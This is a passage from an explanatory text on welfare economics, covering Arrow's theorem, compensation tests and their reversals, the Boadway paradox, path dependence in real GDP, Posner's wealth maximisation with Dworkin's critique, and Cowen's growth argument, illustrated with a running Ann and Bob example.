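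Giving up weak Pareto or non-dictatorship helps even less. Wilson's theorem shows that without weak Pareto, the only possibilities left are dictators, inverse dictators and universal ties, provided that no preference is taboo. Sen gave a moral reason to doubt weak Pareto in 1970, when he proved that on an unrestricted domain it conflicts with letting each person decide some personal matter. But that conflict is separate from Arrow's and doesn't involve independence. Hardly anyone wants to accept a dictator, so most of the debate has been about independence.

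### Arguments for and against independence

Independence saves an analyst a lot of work, because comparing the trade reform with the status quo requires knowing only which of the two each person prefers. But to justify the condition, Arrow also needed to show that it is right to ignore what people think of other policies.

Arrow's example of a candidate who dies after the vote was one attempt to justify the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Hansson objected that the example concerns a different condition. *Individual and Social Welfare* (Pearce 2021) also rejects Arrow's advice to simply cross out the dead candidate's name. The ballots still record where each voter ranked that candidate among the others, and this may help identify the best survivor.

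In 1963 Arrow added the argument that society could in principle observe all preferences among the options open to it, but not preferences about options it could never have. Hansson noted that this does not justify the full independence condition, which applies to every pair of options, including pairs drawn from a longer list of feasible ones.

The political scientist Gerry Mackie makes a similar point with the American presidential election of 2000. Independence sensibly prevents voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln from affecting society's ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore. But it also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, even though he was on the ballot and voters could have been asked about him. Similarly, if a government is considering all three policies for Ann and Bob, it can observe their views on the transfer reform as easily as their views on the other two.

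Another defence of independence is that rules which violate it give voters a reason to misstate their preferences. Iain McLean, a political scientist, warned that without the condition "you have gross manipulability". Under the Borda count, for example, a voter can help a favourite by ranking its main rival last. Borda reportedly answered this objection by saying that he had designed his method for honest people. Manipulation is a serious problem for elections, but less of one when an analyst estimates preferences from what people buy, since few people shop with the aim of influencing a study.

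Arrow also wanted to exclude interpersonal comparisons. The economist Clifford Hildreth replied in 1953 that any rule without a dictator has to settle conflicts between people by looking at their preferences. If that counts as a forbidden comparison, excluding such comparisons eliminates every non-dictatorial rule, even without Arrow's theorem.

Pearce goes further and argues that a rational observer *must* violate independence. The observer in his argument wants to know what each option would be like for each person, but learns only how people rank the options. Before learning this, she lists many possible states of the world. Each state s describes everyone's experience of every option, and she gives option x a score uₛ(x) in that state. Once she learns the profile, she discards the states that do not fit it and ranks the options by the total of the remaining scores:

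V(x) = Σ uₛ(x), summed over the states consistent with the profile.

Pearce assumes that the observer considers every profile possible, treats people symmetrically, and scores x above y in any state where everyone prefers x to y. The observer's totals then produce an ordering for every profile, satisfy weak Pareto and rule out a dictator, so by Arrow's theorem they violate independence. Pearce concludes that the information independence excludes is always useful to such an observer.

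The judgement of Solomon, which the economist Piotr Dworczak suggested to Pearce, shows how. Two women claim a baby, and Solomon proposes to cut it in half. Suppose the first woman would rather lose the baby than see it cut, while the second would rather see it cut than lose it. Solomon gives it to the first. If their attitudes to the cutting were reversed, he would give it to the second. Each woman prefers to have the baby herself in both cases, so a rule that satisfies independence would have to give it to the same woman.

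Such clues can mislead. Sen pointed out that many options can fall within a small interval, so someone who ranks nine policies between x and y need not care much about the difference between x and y. Pearce's observer can allow for this, because she only has to treat the clue as evidence. Pearce's argument seems to refute the idea that rationality requires independence. But it helps much less with the three policies, because the scores uₛ(x) already contain a judgement about how Ann's losses compare with Bob's gains, and Pearce does not say what that judgement should be.

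### The dispute over the welfare function

Before Arrow, many economists expected to settle questions of distribution with a welfare function. Abram Bergson introduced the idea in 1938 and Paul Samuelson developed it in 1947. Their function gives every social state x a score E(x) that reflects somebody's ethical beliefs. If it treats two states as equal whenever everyone is indifferent between them, and people care only about their own consumption, it takes the form

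E(x) = W(U₁(x₁), …, Uₙ(xₙ)),

where xᵢ is person i's consumption and Uᵢ is that person's utility. As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, stress, these utilities can be purely ordinal. If an analyst replaces Ann's utility numbers with others in the same order, W changes to match, and the ranking of social states stays the same.

Arrow wrote in 1950 that, because of his theorem, "we cannot construct a Bergson social welfare function". According to *The Death of Welfare Economics*, a history of the controversy, he repeated this claim in works up to 1963. Ian Little, a British economist, disagreed in 1952. If tastes change, Little wrote, we have "a new world and a new order", and nobody should expect the new ranking to resemble the old one in any particular way. Samuelson made a similar argument in 1967. Three people can rank three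 options in 13³ = 2,197 ways, but a society has only one of these profiles, and a welfare function needs to cover only that one.

For a single profile, the function's ranking exists. Suzumura explains that any transitive but incomplete ranking, such as the Pareto comparison, can be extended to a complete ordering that agrees with it on every pair it ranks. The Pareto comparison ranks no two of Ann and Bob's three policies, so all 13 possible orderings qualify.

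Sen and Arrow had a good answer to the point about profiles. Samuelson had said that the profile "could be any one", so he needed an ordering for each of the 2,197 profiles, which is an aggregation rule with an unrestricted domain. He actually rejected any requirement that the orderings for different profiles be consistent with one another. Fleurbaey and Mongin therefore regard the number of profiles as a distraction, and think the two sides should have argued about which such requirements are reasonable.

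Some limit on which preferences can affect the ranking of two policies seems reasonable. Without one, a welfare function could change from ranking a tariff above free trade to ranking it below because Ann had switched from tea to coffee, with no justification required. But independence is a very demanding way to prevent this.

### Neutrality and welfarism

In 1976 Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and separately Robert Parks, tried to answer Samuelson with theorems about a single profile. Independence has no effect when there is only one profile, so they replaced it with neutrality: if each person's preference between x and y matches their preference between z and w, society must rank x against y as it ranks z against w. They also assumed that the profile is varied enough that every pattern of preferences over three options appears somewhere in it. With weak Pareto, these assumptions imply that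 one person's strict preferences always prevail.

Samuelson's geometric argument reaches the conclusion directly. It applies to Ann and Bob if every pair of consumption levels counts as a social state. The trade reform moves them from (10, 40) to (8, 52), which hurts Ann and helps Bob. By neutrality, society must give the same verdict on every change that hurts Ann and helps Bob.

The verdict cannot be a tie. If it were, (8, 52) and (9, 53) would both tie with (10, 40), and so with each other, although everyone prefers (9, 53). Society must therefore always side with Bob in such conflicts, or always with Ann. If it approves the trade reform, it must also prefer (0, 41) to (10, 40), even though this takes everything from Ann to give Bob one more unit. This theorem applies even to a one-good economy with selfish people, where Arrow's does not.

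Samuelson called the neutrality assumption "gratuitous" and attacked it with an example about dividing 100 chocolates between two people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, Peter is very rich, Paul is destitute, and a reform would move a little of Peter's wealth to Paul. In a second case, Paul is rich and Peter is poor, and a reform would again take from Peter and give to Paul. Paul favours the reform and Peter opposes it in both cases. Under neutrality, society can therefore approve of taking from the rich Peter only if it also approves of taking from the poor Peter.

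Independence does not directly require neutrality, because it applies to the same two states under different preferences, while neutrality applies to different pairs of states. A rule could satisfy independence and still treat the two reforms differently because of who is rich.

Samuelson's critics could reply that Arrow's conditions lead to neutrality anyway. The first step of Arrow's general proof uses only independence, weak Pareto, transitivity and an unrestricted domain to show that a group with power over one pair of options has power over every pair, which is a form of neutrality. Sen concluded that anyone who objects to neutrality has to object to Arrow's conditions too. This was awkward for Samuelson, who had defended independence in 1967. Pearce found that Samuelson conceded the point only in 1987, when he agreed that he and Bergson were "explicitly (and reasonably)" deciding to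 violate independence.

Neutrality is also less absurd in some settings than in Samuelson's. Pearce suggests that it might be quite reasonable for a choice among public projects in which distribution is not obviously at stake. A more general defence rests on welfarism, the view that a ranking of social states should depend only on the utilities people have in them. The textbook chapter *Social Welfare Orderings* derives welfarism from three conditions:

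- The rule accepts every possible list of utility functions.
- If everyone is indifferent between two states, so is society.
- The ranking of two states depends only on people's utilities in those two.

To see why these are enough, suppose that each person gets the same utility from x as from z, and the same from y as from w. Society is then indifferent between x and z, and between y and w, so it must rank x against y the same way it ranks z against w. By the last condition, this ranking carries over to any other case in which the two pairs have those utilities, so society's ranking of the states depends only on the utilities they give people.

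The bad result for Peter and Paul comes from combining welfarism with ordinal utilities that cannot be compared between people, not from welfarism alone. With only those utilities, society knows that Peter loses but not whether he was well off to begin with. If utility levels are comparable, a rich Peter has more utility than a poor one, and society can treat the two reforms differently. Parks concluded that a welfare function must compare people's utilities or be dictatorial. For someone who thinks that only utility matters, that is a strong argument for comparing utilities.

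Samuelson's best reply is that society can look at what people have. Peter's wealth is a fact about the social state, so society can use it to judge, without measuring anyone's satisfaction, that the rich should give to the poor. Fleurbaey and Mongin support him by writing out a welfare function that uses only ordinal preferences and has no dictator. The function compares the goods people hold, and it violates independence because its ranking of two options depends on more of people's preferences than how they rank those two (the section on fairness criteria explains this approach).

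Fleurbaey and Mongin conclude that Arrow's theorem and its single-profile versions did not invalidate welfare functions. They criticize Samuelson almost as strongly, though, because he and Bergson never specified the function's shape. Samuelson had written that "any possible opinion is admissible", so a welfare function could rank the trade reform first, last or anywhere in between. Later economists gave the function a formula with numerical parameters, and then had to justify the values they chose.

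## Compensation tests and their contradictions

Bergson and Samuelson left distribution to whoever chose the welfare function. Another group of economists, centred on the London School of Economics, hoped to judge policies without making that choice. Their test case was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on grain. The repeal helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. HET Website's *The Paretian System* describes Roy Harrod's 1938 challenge to Robbins. Harrod argued that if nobody can compare one person's gain with another's loss, economists cannot recommend even this repeal, and the economist as adviser is "completely stultified".

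Nicholas Kaldor answered in 1939 that the comparison was unnecessary. He argued that economists had a sufficient case for repeal if the gainers could fully compensate the landlords and still be better off. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, quotes him as calling it "a political question" whether the landlords should actually receive anything.

### Four versions of the test

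Suppose a policy would move society from state x to state y. In either state, the government could shift goods between people by lump-sum transfers. The redistributions of y are the states it could reach this way from y, including y itself, and the redistributions of x are defined the same way.

| Test | y is better than x if |
|---|---|
| Kaldor (1939) | some redistribution of y is a Pareto improvement on x |
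| Hicks (1940) | no redistribution of x is a Pareto improvement on y |
| Scitovsky (1941) | y passes both Kaldor's test and Hicks's |
| Samuelson (1950) | for every redistribution of x, some redistribution of y is a Pareto improvement on it |

A change from x to y passes Kaldor's test if the gainers could compensate the losers. It passes Hicks's test if the losers could not bribe the gainers to give up the change. A change from x to y therefore passes Hicks's test exactly when a change from y to x fails Kaldor's.

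Passing Kaldor's test doesn't imply passing Hicks's, or the reverse. Suppose Ann and Bob divide 60 units of a single good, and a policy moves them from 8 for Ann and 52 for Bob to 30 each. The policy fails Kaldor's test because Ann would have to give Bob her whole gain to compensate him. It passes Hicks's test, but so does moving back to the original division. Hicks's test can therefore reject a policy, but passing it is only a weak recommendation.

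Scitovsky's double test is stricter than either the Kaldor test or the Hicks test, but Samuelson thought it still depended too much on the starting distribution. He compared utility frontiers instead. A state's utility frontier is the set of utility combinations that people could have if the state were efficiently redistributed. Two states can share a frontier because they differ only in who gets what, yet one may pass the double test against a third state x while the other fails. Samuelson therefore required that, for a state y to pass against x, the whole frontier of y lie outside that of x.

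Samuelson's test is the strictest of the four as long as y wastes nothing. If y is wasteful, the test can conflict with the Pareto comparison, a problem that Gravel (2001) examines. Suppose a policy raises output to 60 but leaves 12 units rotting in a warehouse, so that Ann and Bob consume (9, 39). Samuelson's test approves the policy because the frontier has moved outward, even though both people are worse off than at the status quo of (10, 40).

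### The tests with a single good

After the trade reform, Bob could pay Ann between 2 and 12 units and leave both better off than under the status quo, so the reform passes Kaldor's test. It also passes Hicks's test, because Bob would want at least 12 units to give up the reform and Ann would offer at most 2.

When there is only one good and transfers are costless, a larger total pushes the frontier outward everywhere. All four tests then rank the three policies by total output, with trade reform first, the status quo second and transfer reform third. This ranking is complete and transitive. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law notes that much theorising in law and economics, where legal rules are chosen to maximise wealth, assumes a case like this.

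The transfer reform's low rank depends on assuming that nothing is lost in transfers. Going back from (20, 25) to (10, 40) passes Kaldor's test because Bob would regain 15 units and could give Ann 10 and keep 5. But a government that could move 10 units from Bob to Ann without loss would not need the transfer reform, which takes 15 from him to give her 10. If every transfer from Bob loses a third of what he gives up, compensating Ann for the return would use up his entire gain, and the return fails the test. The trade reform still passes, since Bob would have to give up only 3 of his 12 units to make up Ann's loss of 2.

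### Reversals

Once there are two goods, a policy and its repeal can both pass Kaldor's test. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) discusses a simple example from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, retold here with fruit.

| State | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 apples | 1 orange |
| y | 1 apple | 2 oranges |

Ann and Bob each prefer having one apple and one orange to having two of the same fruit, and prefer two of the same fruit to just one. In x, Ann has two apples and Bob has one orange. Moving to y takes an apple from Ann and gives Bob a second orange. But Bob could then give Ann an orange. She would have one of each fruit, which she prefers to the two apples she had in x, and he would have one orange, as before.

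In the reverse move, from y to x, Ann gains an apple and Bob loses an orange. Ann could then give Bob an apple. He would have one of each, which he prefers to two oranges, and she would have one apple, as before. So both moves pass the weak form of Kaldor's test, which requires that compensation could leave the loser better off and the gainer no worse off.

Cutting up the fruit makes both people strictly better off. Suppose each person's utility from a apples and o oranges is √a + √o. If Bob gives Ann nine-tenths of an orange after the move to y, her utility is about 1.95, up from 1.41 in x, and his is about 1.05, up from 1. The move back to x works the same way.

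The fruit is badly divided in both states. In x, Ann could swap an apple for part of Bob's orange and both would be better off, without any change of policy. The imagined compensation includes a gain from mixing the fruit, and Kaldor's test counts that gain in favor of whichever policy is being considered.

Contradictions can also arise when nobody could improve on either state by trading the available goods, as in the example Tibor Scitovsky published in 1941. Steve Randy Waldman gives an example of this kind in *The perils of Potential Pareto* (2014). A winemaker prefers bourbon and a distiller prefers wine. The authorities consider turning cornfields into vineyards, which would enrich the winemaker at the distiller's expense.

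The extra wine is worth most when the distiller, who prefers wine, is rich, as he is before the cornfields become vineyards. If he received enough of the winemaker's new income, he could buy more of what he likes than he could before, so the change passes Kaldor's test. After the change, the winemaker is rich and his taste for bourbon carries more weight, so turning the vineyards back into cornfields passes too. Both changes pass because which economy is larger depends on who consumes its output.

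### Cycles under the double test

Scitovsky called the reversal an "absurd result" and proposed the double test to prevent it. Under that test, neither x nor y is better in the fruit example. But in 1955 the economist William Gorman showed that the double test can be intransitive, and Waldman shows that its ranking can even form a cycle.

Suppose, for example, that the government can divide the goods in three ways under each of three policies. Each pair of numbers gives Ann's and Bob's ordinal utilities.

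| Policy | Ann gets most | Middle division | Bob gets most | What happens without compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (31, 11) | (20, 20) | (12, 32) | (31, 11) |
| 2 | (32, 12) | (21, 21) | (10, 30) | (21, 21) |
| 3 | (30, 10) | (22, 22) | (11, 31) | (11, 31) |

Policy 2 beats policy 1 because redistribution under policy 2 can reach (32, 12), which is better for both people than policy 1's outcome of (31, 11). Nothing available under policy 1 is better for both than policy 2's outcome of (21, 21). In the same way, policy 3 beats policy 2 by reaching (22, 22), and policy 1 beats policy 3 by reaching (12, 32).

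The policies rank differently in each column: 2, 1, 3 in the first, 3, 2, 1 in the second and 1, 3, 2 in the third. Three voters with these rankings would produce a majority cycle, and here divisions of the goods take the place of voters. Samuelson's test requires a policy to win in every column, so it avoids the cycle but ranks none of the three. Gravel proves that, in a standard economic setting, the intransitivity disappears only when the frontiers being compared do not cross.

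Arrow described Scitovsky's reversal in an early draft of the impossibility theorem, a note for the RAND Corporation that Waldman quotes, and wrote that "this phenomenon is very general". The compensation tests also violate independence, because their ranking of x and y depends on what people think of redistributions that nobody plans to carry out. They therefore use more information than Arrow's theorem allows, and they still fail to produce an ordering.

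### Adding up compensating variations

Applied economists rarely trace utility frontiers. In a cost–benefit analysis they usually estimate each person's compensating variation, the sum that could be taken from the person after the change and leave them as well off as before it. Let eₕ(p, u) be the least that person h must spend at prices p to reach utility u. If a policy changes prices from p to p′ and the person's utility from u to u′, the compensating variation is

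CVₕ = eₕ(p′, u′) − eₕ(p′, u).

A policy passes if these amounts add up to more than zero. In the trade reform they are −2 for Ann and 12 for Bob, and the sum of 10 is the increase in output. In 1974 the Canadian economist Robin Boadway showed that a positive sum does not always mean that the gainers could compensate the losers.

Suppose an economy has two people, Ann and Bob, and one unit of each of two goods. Both people have Cobb–Douglas preferences. Ann always spends 75% of her income on good 1 and 25% on good 2, and Bob does the reverse. They share a total income of 1 equally, so the price of each good is 0.5. The government then transfers 0.2 in income from Bob to Ann, and production does not change.

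Because Ann favours good 1 and now has more to spend, its price rises to 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the price of good 2 falls to 0.4. With Cobb–Douglas preferences, the income a person needs to match their old utility is their old income multiplied, for each good, by the ratio of its new price to its old price raised to the power of that good's share of their spending. Ann needs 0.5 × 1.2^0.75 × 0.8^0.25, or about 0.542, and Bob needs 0.5 × 1.2^0.25 × 0.8^0.75, or about 0.443.

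| | Ann | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income after the transfer | 0.700 | 0.300 | 1.000 |
| Income needed to match old utility | 0.542 | 0.443 | 0.985 |
| Compensating variation | 0.158 | −0.143 | 0.015 |

The sum shows a gain of about 1.5% of total income from a pure transfer and a further gain of about 1.6% from reversing it, even though the reversal returns everyone to where they began. Yet both allocations are efficient and use the same goods, so neither move passes Kaldor's test.

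The error comes from treating the price of good 2 as fixed. Bob needs only 0.443 to get back to his old utility because good 2, his favourite, has become cheap now that he has less to spend on it. If Ann paid him the 0.143, his spending would push its price up from 0.40 to about 0.47. He would then need about 0.485 to be as well off as before, but would have only 0.443. Ann would have to pay more, which would raise the price again, and full compensation would return them both to the starting point.

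A policy can therefore show a gain while making the economy poorer. Baqaee and Burstein (2026) point out in *Aggregate Productivity with Heterogeneous Agents* that one can combine such a transfer with a small fall in productivity. If 1% of each good disappeared during the transfer to Ann, the sum would still be positive, at about 0.5% of income.

Blackorby and Donaldson (1990), in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, concluded that when lump-sum transfers are possible, a positive sum is necessary but not sufficient for a potential Pareto improvement. They found that reversals and cycles can be ruled out only if all households have almost identical preferences of a special kind, under which people at every income level divide an extra pound between goods in the same proportions. No real economy meets this condition. One remedy is to measure the variations at the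 prices that would prevail if the compensation were paid. Johansson and Kriström (2022), in *The Boadway Paradox Revisited*, show that this brings the sum for a pure transfer to zero. The section on aggregate productivity takes up this approach.

### How much the contradictions matter in practice

Just and colleagues argue that reversals are no reason to abandon cost–benefit analysis. With fixed production possibilities, they say, a reversal requires an inferior good, one that people buy less of as their incomes rise. With changing possibilities, it requires a policy that lets the economy produce more of some goods but less of others. New technology and infrastructure usually add to what an economy can produce without reducing its capacity to produce any good. *Scitovsky reversals in benefit-cost analysis with normal goods* finds that without inferior goods, a reversal requires each person's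 luxury to be the other's necessity, and judges this highly unlikely.

The claim about inferior goods is too strong. The proof measures all compensation in units of one good, but in the fruit example Bob would give compensation in oranges and Ann in apples. With the utility √a + √o, neither fruit is inferior for either person, and the reversal still happens. The proof also doesn't cover sums of money at market prices. Both goods in the Boadway example are normal, and the sum is positive in both directions. Many regulations are meant to change production so that people get more of one thing and less of another, such as cleaner air and less steel.

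A better defence is that the false gain shrinks much faster than the transfer. The false gain of 1.5% came from transferring a fifth of the economy's income. A transfer of 2% of income moves the prices only to 0.51 and 0.49, and the false gain falls to about 0.015%, a hundredth of what it was. For a bridge or a local bus line, errors in the traffic forecast will surely matter more. A national tariff reform can change relative prices a good deal, so the paradox deserves more attention there. Baqaee and Burstein also show that small transfers cause larger errors when prices differ from marginal costs. If Ann's purchases carry a higher markup than Bob's, moving money to her raises the measured gain roughly in proportion to the transfer, even when the economy could not make both of them better off.

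### Unpaid compensation and the weight of money

Even a consistent test would still face the ethical objection. If Bob compensates Ann after the trade reform, the result is a Pareto improvement on the status quo, and nobody needs a compensation test to recommend it. The test makes a difference only if Bob does not pay, and then Ann has 8 units instead of 10. The fact that he could have paid her does not reduce her loss. Ian Little raised this objection in 1950, using the example of a change that enriches the rich so much that they could overcompensate the poor, but don't. He doubted that many people in England would call this an increase in the community's wealth.

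Hicks saw the difficulty in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939), where he wrote that reforms without compensation had left "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He did not think that losers should always receive compensation, because he believed there could be no generally acceptable principle for deciding who deserved it. But the standard he proposed was much more demanding than the test named after him. He urged economists to consider every reform together with some way of compensating the losers, to count any output lost in doing so, and to withhold approval until they had judged the whole package.

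His reason for keeping the two questions apart was practical. If economists reject every efficient reform that has bad distributive effects, they may end up judging policies by distribution alone, and society will lose gains that it could have shared. Kaldor's defenders similarly say that the test only identifies what is economically possible and leaves the decision to politicians. (Hicks later added that losses might even out over many reforms, which the next section examines.)

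This division of labour makes sense when there is only one good. An economist can report that the trade reform yields ten more units without having a view on who should get them. The division fails when there are several goods and the frontiers cross, because the economist cannot say which policy produces more until somebody has settled the distribution. Even with one good, the report is not a recommendation. Kaldor went further than this division allows when he said that it was "quite sufficient" for the economist's case to show that compensation was possible.

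Measuring gains in money raises a separate problem, because what people will pay depends on what they have. Suppose a government can build a park near Ann, who consumes 10 units, or near Bob, who consumes 40. Each would give up a fifth of their consumption to have it nearby, so Ann would pay 2 units and Bob 8. If the park costs the same in either place, an unweighted cost–benefit analysis favors building it near Bob. If they swapped incomes and kept their tastes, it would favor building it near Ann.

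In *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, Glick and Lozada (2021) object on these grounds to using such tests in court, where every case has a loser and the richer party can usually offer more. Voluntary trade does not solve the problem. *Social Consensus and the Value of Efficiency* describes a cold and hungry person who trades a warm jacket for food with someone who is neither. Both gain, but the jacket may well have gone to the person who needed it less.

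In the same 1939 paper, Hicks rejected the utilitarian sum because economists had no good reason to prefer one set of weights to another, and equal weights were "just one possible system of weights like the rest". He also criticised Marshall and Pigou for ignoring the different value of money to rich and poor. Adding up compensating variations has both faults, because it gives a pound the same weight whoever gains or loses it. That is as much a value judgement as giving Ann's pounds double weight. Blackorby and Donaldson considered the ethical judgements behind this second sum indefensible. An analyst can at least make those judgements visible by reporting Ann's loss of 2 and Bob's gain of 12 along with the total of 10.

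## Total output and long-run growth as criteria

With a single good, total output is easy to measure, and the trade reform ranks first by this criterion. A real economy produces many goods and services, such as steel and haircuts, so adding them up requires deciding how much each is worth relative to the others. National statisticians use market prices. Some writers judge policies by the resulting total, either because they value wealth itself or because they expect growth to benefit nearly everyone in time.

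### Real GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a period. Real GDP strips out price changes, usually with a chained index. Statisticians take the growth in the quantity of each good over a short period and average these growth rates, weighting each good by its share of total spending. They then update the weights, repeat the calculation for the next period, and link the results. With very short periods, this becomes

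log Y(t) = ∫₀ᵗ Σᵢ sᵢ(τ) (d log cᵢ(τ)/dτ) dτ,

where cᵢ is the total consumption of good i, sᵢ is its share of spending, and Y is 1 at the start.

The spending shares depend on who has the money. In an appendix, Baqaee and Burstein use an economy with two goods and two Cobb–Douglas consumers to show what can go wrong. Suppose, as in the Boadway example, that Ann spends 75% of her income on good 1 and Bob spends 25% of his. Ann starts with all the income. It gradually moves to Bob while output of both goods falls, and then returns to Ann as output recovers.

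| Stage | Bob's share of income | Weight of good 1 | Output of good 1 | Output of good 2 | Real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 75% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Halfway through the fall | 50% | 50% | 88 | 78 | 85 |
| Lowest point | 100% | 25% | 61 | 61 | 63 |
| End | 0% | 75% | 100 | 100 | 104 |

Most of the fall in good 1 comes late, when Bob has most of the income and good 1 has a low weight. Real GDP therefore falls by only 37%, although output of each good falls by 39%. In the recovery, both goods grow at the same rate, so the weights make no difference. The economy ends exactly where it began, but real GDP is 4% higher. (The change in log GDP is a twelfth of the difference between Ann's and Bob's spending shares on good 1.) If 1% of each good then disappeared, real GDP would still be 3% above its starting level, even though there would be less of each good to consume.

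Ten such loops would raise real GDP by about 52%, and ten in reverse would lower it by about a third. The change in real GDP therefore depends on the path the economy takes as well as on where it starts and ends. This problem would disappear if everyone divided spending between goods in the same proportions at every income, because the weights would then not depend on who had the money.

The example is extreme because all the income changes hands twice. If only a tenth of it moved and output fell by 5%, the false gain would be about 0.04%. Path dependence is therefore a weak reason to distrust one year's growth figure, but a stronger reason to distrust comparisons across decades in which incomes and production both changed a lot.

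Statisticians could avoid the problem by using the same prices throughout, but then the ranking may depend on which prices they choose. Suppose a policy changes output from 100 units of each good to 120 of good 1 and 85 of good 2. If both goods cost £1, total output rises from £200 to £205. If good 2 costs £2 instead, the total falls from £300 to £290.

Markups distort real GDP, just as they distort the sum of compensating variations. Suppose Ann buys only a good that sells for 50% more than it costs to make, Bob buys only a good that sells at cost, and the two spend equal amounts. If 2% of the economy's income moves from Bob to Ann, some workers switch to making her good. An hour of their work there produces output worth 50% more at market prices, so this pure transfer raises real GDP by about 0.8%.

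### Wealth maximisation

In 1979 the American legal scholar Richard Posner proposed that legal rules should maximise a society's wealth. He counted as wealth the money value of everything people have, including things they do not sell, such as leisure, so his measure is broader than GDP. A thing's value to its owner is the least they would accept for it, and its value to anyone else is the most they are willing and able to pay. Glick and Lozada trace to Posner the view that efficiency in this sense does and should guide the common law, the law that judges make by deciding cases.

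Posner presented his standard as an improvement on utilitarianism. A utilitarian may have to side with a thief who enjoys stolen goods more than their owner did. Under Posner's standard, the thief's enjoyment counts only if he could pay for the goods, and people mostly earn money by producing something that others want. Judges could also look at what people pay instead of guessing how happy they are.

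Posner also appealed to consent. Someone who buys a lottery ticket accepts the risk of losing. Similarly, he argued, if a rule about accidents lowers every driver's expected costs, drivers would have agreed to it in advance, including those who are later injured and receive nothing.

Posner acknowledged what his standard implies. In one of his examples, a poor family's child will be a dwarf without a scarce pituitary extract that the family cannot afford. A rich family wants the same extract to add a few inches to a child who will reach normal height anyway. In Posner's sense, the extract is more valuable to the rich family.

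The philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied in 1980 in *Is Wealth a Value?* He imagined that Derek would sell a book he owns for $2 and that Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without payment, which raises wealth by a dollar. Dworkin then supposed that Derek is poor and ill, that the book is one of his few comforts, and that he would sell it for $2 only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and might read the book some day.

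Dworkin argued that the tyrant's act produces no gain at all, so a defender of wealth maximisation could not answer him by saying that its unfairness outweighs the gain. If wealth were valuable in itself, the second situation would be better than the first in at least one respect, and Dworkin could not see one. He also denied that an agreement people would have made binds them as a real one does. Ann would probably have accepted the trade reform if she had had an even chance of being Bob, but she never had that chance.

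Dworkin seems right that wealth is not valuable in itself. It may still be a good means to other things, and by 1990 Posner was relying mainly on the more practical argument that people in societies with fairly free markets tend to be richer, freer and more content. Anyone who defends wealth maximisation this way must also show that the people who lose from particular policies eventually share in the benefits.

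### Gains that even out

The American economist Harold Hotelling had made an argument of this kind in 1938. He wanted railways and bridges to charge only the cost of serving one more user, with taxes covering the rest. Any single project might hurt some taxpayers, but he expected the benefits of a large programme to be spread randomly enough that most people in every region would be better off. Hicks extended the idea in 1941 to a society that organised all its production on this principle. He thought almost everyone would very probably be better off after a long enough time.

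Suppose a government adopts 100 policies like the trade reform, and under each one either Ann or Bob gains 12 units and the other loses 2. If a fair coin decides who wins each time, each person expects to gain 5 units per policy, with a standard deviation of 7. Over 100 independent policies, the expected gain is 500 and the standard deviation is 7 × √100 = 70. A person would end up behind only if they won fewer than 15 times, and the chance of that is less than one in a trillion.

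If Ann loses every time, she loses 200 units and Bob gains 1,200. Total output rises by 1,000 in both cases, so no one can tell from the total which one happened.

Between these extremes, Ann's expected gain per policy is 14p − 2, where p is her chance of winning, so she comes out ahead on average if she wins more than one policy in seven. That threshold is low because the gains are six times as large as the losses. Policies also pass Kaldor's test when the gains are only slightly larger than the losses. If the winner got 3 units and the loser still lost 2, Ann would need to win more than two in five.

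The order of the policies can also matter. If the losses are permanent, five in a row would wipe out Ann's original 10 units. Even with a fair coin, she has a 1 in 32 chance of losing the first five, and she can't live on later gains in the meantime. Bob, who starts with 40, could survive a much longer run of losses.

Losses from real policies are not randomly distributed. A factory worker who loses from one tariff cut is more likely to lose from the next because of their skills and where they live. Analysts who measure benefits by willingness to pay will also tend to choose projects that favour the rich, such as the park near Bob. The argument therefore works best for many small, unrelated projects, and a government that relies on it ought to check whether the same people keep losing. If they do, the government can compensate them, but then it is no longer judging policies by output alone.

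### Cowen's case for growth

In *Stubborn Attachments*, first published in 2018, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) bases his argument on compound growth instead of luck. He accepts that hardly any policy is a Pareto improvement and that Arrow's theorem makes it hard to weigh gains against losses. But he thinks it is easy to compare a much richer society with a poorer one. In *The Case for the Longer Term*, he writes that life in the much richer society is better for virtually everyone, and that Denmark today is a much better place to live than Denmark in 1930. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he adds that people show this preference by where they choose to migrate.

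If everyone prefers the richer society, weak Pareto ranks it higher, and the conflict that Arrow's proof needs does not arise. But most Danes of 1930 are dead, and although Cowen's comparison shows that almost anyone would rather live in the later society, it does not show that growth compensated the people who bore its costs.

Cowen wants governments to maximise the sustainable long-run growth of "Wealth Plus" rather than GDP as they now measure it. His measure also includes leisure, unpaid work at home and the natural environment. A burst of growth that ends in revolution, as he thinks happened under the Shah of Iran, does not count as sustainable.

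Small differences in growth rates lead to large differences in output over time. After a century, an economy growing at 1% a year is 2.7 times its original size, and one growing at 2% is 7.2 times. Cowen calculates that if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, it would have been no richer in 1990 than Mexico was.

This can reverse the case for redistribution even for someone who cares only about the poor. Suppose the economy would grow at 2% a year under the status quo but only 1% under the transfer reform, which immediately doubles Ann's consumption from 10 to 20. After 70 years, people in her position would have about 40 units under either policy, and after a century, 54 with the reform and 72 without it. Cowen therefore favours redistribution only up to the point that maximises sustainable growth. That can still be a good deal of redistribution,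 since programmes that feed or educate poor children may raise growth.

The argument also depends on how much the distant future matters. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the difference of 18 units after a century counts for only 0.14 units today. Cowen argues that distance in time does not make well-being less important, just as distance in space does not.

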